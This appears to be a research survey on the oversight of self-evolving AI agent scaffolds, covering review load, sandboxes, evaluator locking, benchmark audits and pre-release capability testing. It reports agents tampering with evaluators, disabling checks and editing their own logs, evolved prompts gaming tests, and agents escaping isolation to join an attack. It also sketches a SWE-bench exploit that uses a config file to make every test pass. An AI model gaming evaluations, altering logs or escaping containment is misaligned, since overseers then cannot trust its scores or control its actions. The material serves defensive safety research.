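Other evolved prompts also show plainly what the search found. In the experiment by Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi on repeated optimisation, GEPA's prompt grew from 103 lines to 195 in the second phase. It includes the exact folder and status code that the test checks for in a web-server task, and the phrases that the test checks for in the output of a statistics program. Anyone who knows the benchmark would recognise this as overfitting. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), neither the agents nor GEPA saw the label that marked something as unsafe, but the evolved prompts explicitly describe signals that help to predict it.

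### How much there is to read

Suppose a search makes 80 edits of 150 lines each, and a careful reviewer reads 300 lines an hour. These numbers are only illustrative. Reading everything would take

$$\frac{80 \times 150}{300} = \frac{12{,}000}{300} = 40 \text{ hours}.$$

The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations on SWE-bench took about two weeks, so one person could keep up by spending half of each working day on review. If a faster search made the same 80 edits every day, the job would need five full-time reviewers. People can cut the load by reading less, but then they miss more:

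| What people read | Lines | Hours | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | 12,000 | 40 | Exploits they don't recognise |
| Edits that an automatic auditor flags, if it flags 63% | 7,560 | 25 | Also, bad edits that the auditor overlooks |
| A random quarter of the edits | 3,000 | 10 | Also, any particular bad edit, with a 75% chance |
| Six edits that led to the final agent | 900 | 3 | Also, exploits in other branches |

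The audit of harness tampering flagged 63% of Darwin Gödel Machine iterations. The same auditor missed about a quarter of the bad edits that researchers had planted to test it. Reading only the final agent's lineage takes the least effort and covers all the code that people would use, but an exploit in another branch can still waste much of the search.

These hours cover only the edits, and the logs of what the agents did are far longer. One evaluation in Meta-Harness can produce 10 million tokens, or roughly 7.5 million words. At 250 words a minute, a person would need 500 hours to read them. In practice, people have to use programs and language models to select which logs to read.

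Designers can also make a search easier to review. In AlphaEvolve, markers in the code show which regions the system is supposed to improve. If the search enforces such limits, reviewers know that everything outside the markers is unchanged, though the search cannot improve that code. In Agentic Harness Engineering, by Lin and colleagues, the editor predicts the effects of each edit, so a reviewer can compare the prediction with the result before deciding whether to read the code closely.

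### When the text is readable but its effect is not

A reviewer can understand every line of an edit and still misjudge what it does. Agents 6 and 24 in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive pursued the same goal with very different results. AFlow's workflow looked harmless but removed most of its agent's refusals.

Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by reversing GEPA's reward, so that it searched for text that would make a model fail at competition mathematics. The search could add distractions such as trivia, but the prompt could not contradict the task and had to keep all the information needed to solve it. The resulting text cut GPT-5 Mini's score on AIME-2025 from 76% to 10%. A reviewer would probably notice something odd about the prompt but would not predict such a large drop. An ordinary search for higher scores would not favour this prompt, but the experiment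 suggests that wording that only seems odd could also have a large effect on behaviour nobody measures.

Removing an exploit can leave similar traces. In a few cases, Biddulph and Carroll's sanitising model deleted the main description of an exploit but left wording that still encouraged it, so exploitation decreased but did not disappear. One prompt contained the sentence "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". Some questions in that setting included a fake grading script as their hint, and this sentence made the model copy the script's answer more often. Another prompt included a recommendation to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance", which tended to make the model confirm users' delusions with pseudoscience.

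Interactions between edits become harder to follow as the edits accumulate. A lineage of 20 edits contains 190 pairs, and the two edits in any pair might behave differently together than apart. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic too complex for people to understand or control.

Researchers can check whether an edit does what they think it does by removing it and running the agent again. Testing 20 edits this way, on 60 tasks each, takes 1,200 task attempts and would cost about $7,000 at the Darwin Gödel Machine's prices. Testing the removal of every pair would take 11,400 attempts and cost about $66,500, roughly three times as much as the original search. So people can test only a few suspicious combinations.

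### Sandboxes, time limits and lineage

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in sandboxes, where they had limited network access and could not change the host computer. Each run had a strict time limit, and the agents could only work on coding. The researchers monitored scores and code changes, kept every version in the archive, and did not deploy any evolved agent in real software development.

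A sandbox limits the harm an agent can do outside it, but it doesn't make the agent's score trustworthy. Agent 114, for example, disabled the check on invented tool calls without leaving its sandbox. A time limit stops an endless run, but not a harmful action that finishes before the limit. It also applies to each run separately, so it doesn't limit the number of generations.

Sandboxes can also fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by staff of METR and Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The investigation did not show that these agents had evolved scaffolds, so it is evidence about containment in general. According to Axios' *AI's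 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers say that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. People who run a scaffold search should therefore plan for sandbox failures, for instance by keeping passwords and valuable data off the machine.

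If reviewers find an exploit, they can use the lineage to trace the edit that introduced it, identify every version descended from it and return to an earlier one. Returning to an earlier version discards the useful edits that came later. Deleting only the bad edit keeps them, but some may depend on the deleted code, so the repaired agent needs testing again. Restoring old code doesn't undo anything the agent did outside the sandbox.

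A lineage is also only as reliable as the program that records it. If an agent can change its own logs, as agent 114 did, reviewers may be reading an altered history. A separate program should save the edits, logs and scores where the agent can't write.

### Keeping the evaluator out of reach

Lilian Weng applies this principle to the whole system in her survey of the field, *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (2026). She argues that the evaluator and the controls on an agent's permissions should sit outside the loop that changes the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it.

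*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) measured the effect of this separation. Agents were given three machine-learning tasks: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. Each agent worked in a folder with the training code, evaluation code and data, and it could edit any file there. The researchers tried four levels of protection.

With the evaluator locked, the system ignored any changes to the evaluation code in the folder and calculated the score with a clean copy stored elsewhere. With the test data blocked, training code that tried to open the test data got an error. To find the worst case, the researchers ran scripted attacks 120 times per model at each level:

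| Protection | Attacks that changed the evaluator | Attacks that read the test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% succeeded | 100% succeeded |
| Evaluator locked | 0% | 100% |
| Test data blocked | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each protection stopped only the attack it was designed for. Locking the evaluator ensures that the system calculates the score correctly, but a model that saw the answers during training can still get an inflated score.

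The researchers then asked ordinary agents only to improve the score, without mentioning the evaluator. These agents tampered with the evaluation in half of the 240 runs per model when there was no lock, and in none when there was one. The researchers recorded no attempts to read the test data, although their logging could miss reads by separate programs that the training code started.

The 50% figure is a poor estimate of how often agents cheat in general. It combines two kinds of agent with equal numbers of runs and was the same for both models, so the result would look the same if one kind of agent always tampered and the other never did. Any edit to the main evaluation script also counted as an attempt, whatever its purpose. The two models, TinyLlama and a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, are small and old. The result for locking is more dependable because the agent's edits can't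 affect a score that comes from a separate copy.

The lock increased the median running time of ordinary agents by about 25% to 31%. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, full protection added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra checks and repeated evaluations that active agents trigger. A similar slowdown would add about four days to a two-week scaffold search, which seems reasonable in return for a score that the agents can't edit.

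### Auditing the benchmark before the search

Locking the evaluator's files doesn't help if the evaluator relies on something else that the agent can change. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a flaw in SWE-bench. Before scoring a patch, the benchmark restores the original test files but leaves any other files the agent has created. The agent can therefore add a nine-line configuration file that the testing program loads automatically and that changes every result to a pass. If an edit made a scaffold add this file to every patch, the file would take up nine of the 12,000 lines in the review example.

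The researchers built BenchJack to find such flaws before agents do. It directs a coding agent through three steps:

1. The agent studies how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, and notes where the evaluator handles anything the tested agent can influence.
2. It looks for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers that are available during the test, weak matching of text, and an evaluator that shares an environment with the agent.
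3. It writes an exploit and runs it through the benchmark's official procedure, using only information and actions that a tested model would have.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits earned nearly perfect scores on nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, without solving a single task. The score on the tenth, AgentBench, stayed below 90% because its tasks vary more and the same exploit didn't work on all of them. These results show that the exploits are possible, but not how often a scaffold search would find them. Many of the reported gains from evolved scaffolds were measured on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, so anyone who runs a search on either benchmark should check the winning scaffold for such exploits.

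Repairing a benchmark can be harder than finding its flaws. In one experiment, a second coding agent patched each benchmark and BenchJack attacked it again. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack found enough new ones that the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The researchers conclude that when an agent and its evaluator share an environment, patches aren't enough, and designers have to separate the two.

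The four benchmarks where repair worked well already had better isolation. Three rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. BenchJack found no further exploits on those two, but another attacker might. The attacker and the repairer both ran on Claude Code, so they may have missed the same exploits. The researchers also provide a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark designers and recommend attacking every benchmark before release.

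Biddulph and Carroll suggest a less adversarial audit, in which developers run a prompt search on a training task, read the evolved prompt for exploits, and fix the task before training a model on it. Because the search optimises only for a higher score, it reveals exploits that ordinary optimisation is likely to find, but it could miss rare ones that a deliberate attack would uncover. Developers could also run this test before a long scaffold search, since evolving a prompt usually takes much less compute.

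### Held-out checks and approval before release

Locks and audits protect the score, but people still need to know whether an improvement carries over to other tasks. According to *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity*, systems that evolve scaffolds usually report gains on a single set of tasks, with no held-out set.

A held-out set also becomes less reliable if people use it to choose between agents, because the winner's score then includes luck, as it does in the search itself. The team then needs new tasks to measure how well the chosen agent performs. Even new tasks won't reveal a shortcut if they contain the flaw it exploits, as the LiveMath questions did.

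The last safeguard is a person who decides whether to release the agent. Weng recommends human review at important decision points, along with held-out tests and audits of the agents' logs. She thinks people should "move up the stack" and supervise at a higher level rather than leave the process entirely, but she says it is still an open question how much of this oversight people can automate.

If a reviewer has to approve only the finished scaffold, before release, they make one decision per search. They can compare it with the starting scaffold line by line, without reading code that later edits removed. They should also see its results on sealed tasks, its scores against any safety thresholds, and a list of what the agent can access. The list matters because one line of code may add a permission that greatly increases the damage a mistake could do.

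An approval covers only the version the reviewer examined. TTHE, the system that keeps searching while the agent works, may replace its scaffold after every batch of tasks. Reviewing each new version would slow the system down, but approving only the first would leave later ones unchecked. One compromise is to let such a system freely change a small part of the scaffold, such as its notes on past tasks, and require new approval for changes to tools or permissions. However, notes can also make an agent less safe, as the SE-Agent experiment showed.

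The same problem arises when people replace the model. A scaffold that behaves well with one model may not behave well with another, so the reviewer has to approve the scaffold and model together.

### When a capability test goes out of date

AI developers test models before release partly to find out whether they could help someone cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack. Each test uses a particular scaffold. If a user later evolves a better one, the same model may be able to do things the test suggested it couldn't.

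The Darwin Gödel Machine evolved a scaffold that raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench from 19.0% to 59.5% without retraining the model. A developer who had set a warning level of 50% and tested only with the basic scaffold would have thought the model was far below it. But the starting scaffold was deliberately simple, and a competent developer would have used a better one. Searches that start from stronger scaffolds tend to gain much less.

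Even a modest improvement can matter for a task with many steps. If an agent must complete ten steps and succeeds at each with probability 0.8, it finishes the task 11% of the time. If a better scaffold raises that probability to 0.9, it finishes 35% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide because they assume that the steps are independent and that the agent can't recover from a mistake.

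An attacker may not need much money to evolve a scaffold for a harmful task. In *Evo-Bench*, one model found a scaffold that gained 13.8 points on held-out tasks for less than $40 in its own model calls. The attacker would still need a way to score progress on the harmful task, which may be difficult outside fields like hacking, where a computer can often check whether an attack succeeded.

Developers can prepare by running a scaffold search themselves before release. If the search raises the score on a dangerous task by 12 points in a week, the original test understated what the model can do. The developer can then lower its warning level to allow for further gains. For example, if the danger level is 70% and the allowance is 15 points, the developer would tighten its safeguards once a model reached 55%. The right allowance is uncertain because outsiders may search for longer or start from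 a better idea.

Some safety rules already take scaffolds into account. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, requires companies that choose to sign it to test models that could pose systemic risks. The tests must match the scaffolds and tools the company expects in real use, as well as the methods that realistic attackers could apply. The company must also update its safety report if the model's capabilities or uses change enough to undermine the report's conclusions. One example in the code is a model gaining access to additional tools.

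Developers have included similar rules in their policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best scaffolds available at the time. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, since replaced, required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities. By comparison, the ten-round search in *Agentic Harness Engineering* took about 32 hours.

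These rules put the duty on the developer, who may not know that a user has evolved a better scaffold. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for dangerous requests and restrict access. If it has published the weights, anyone can run the search privately, and the company can't take the model back. In that case, the tests before release have to allow for better scaffolds.
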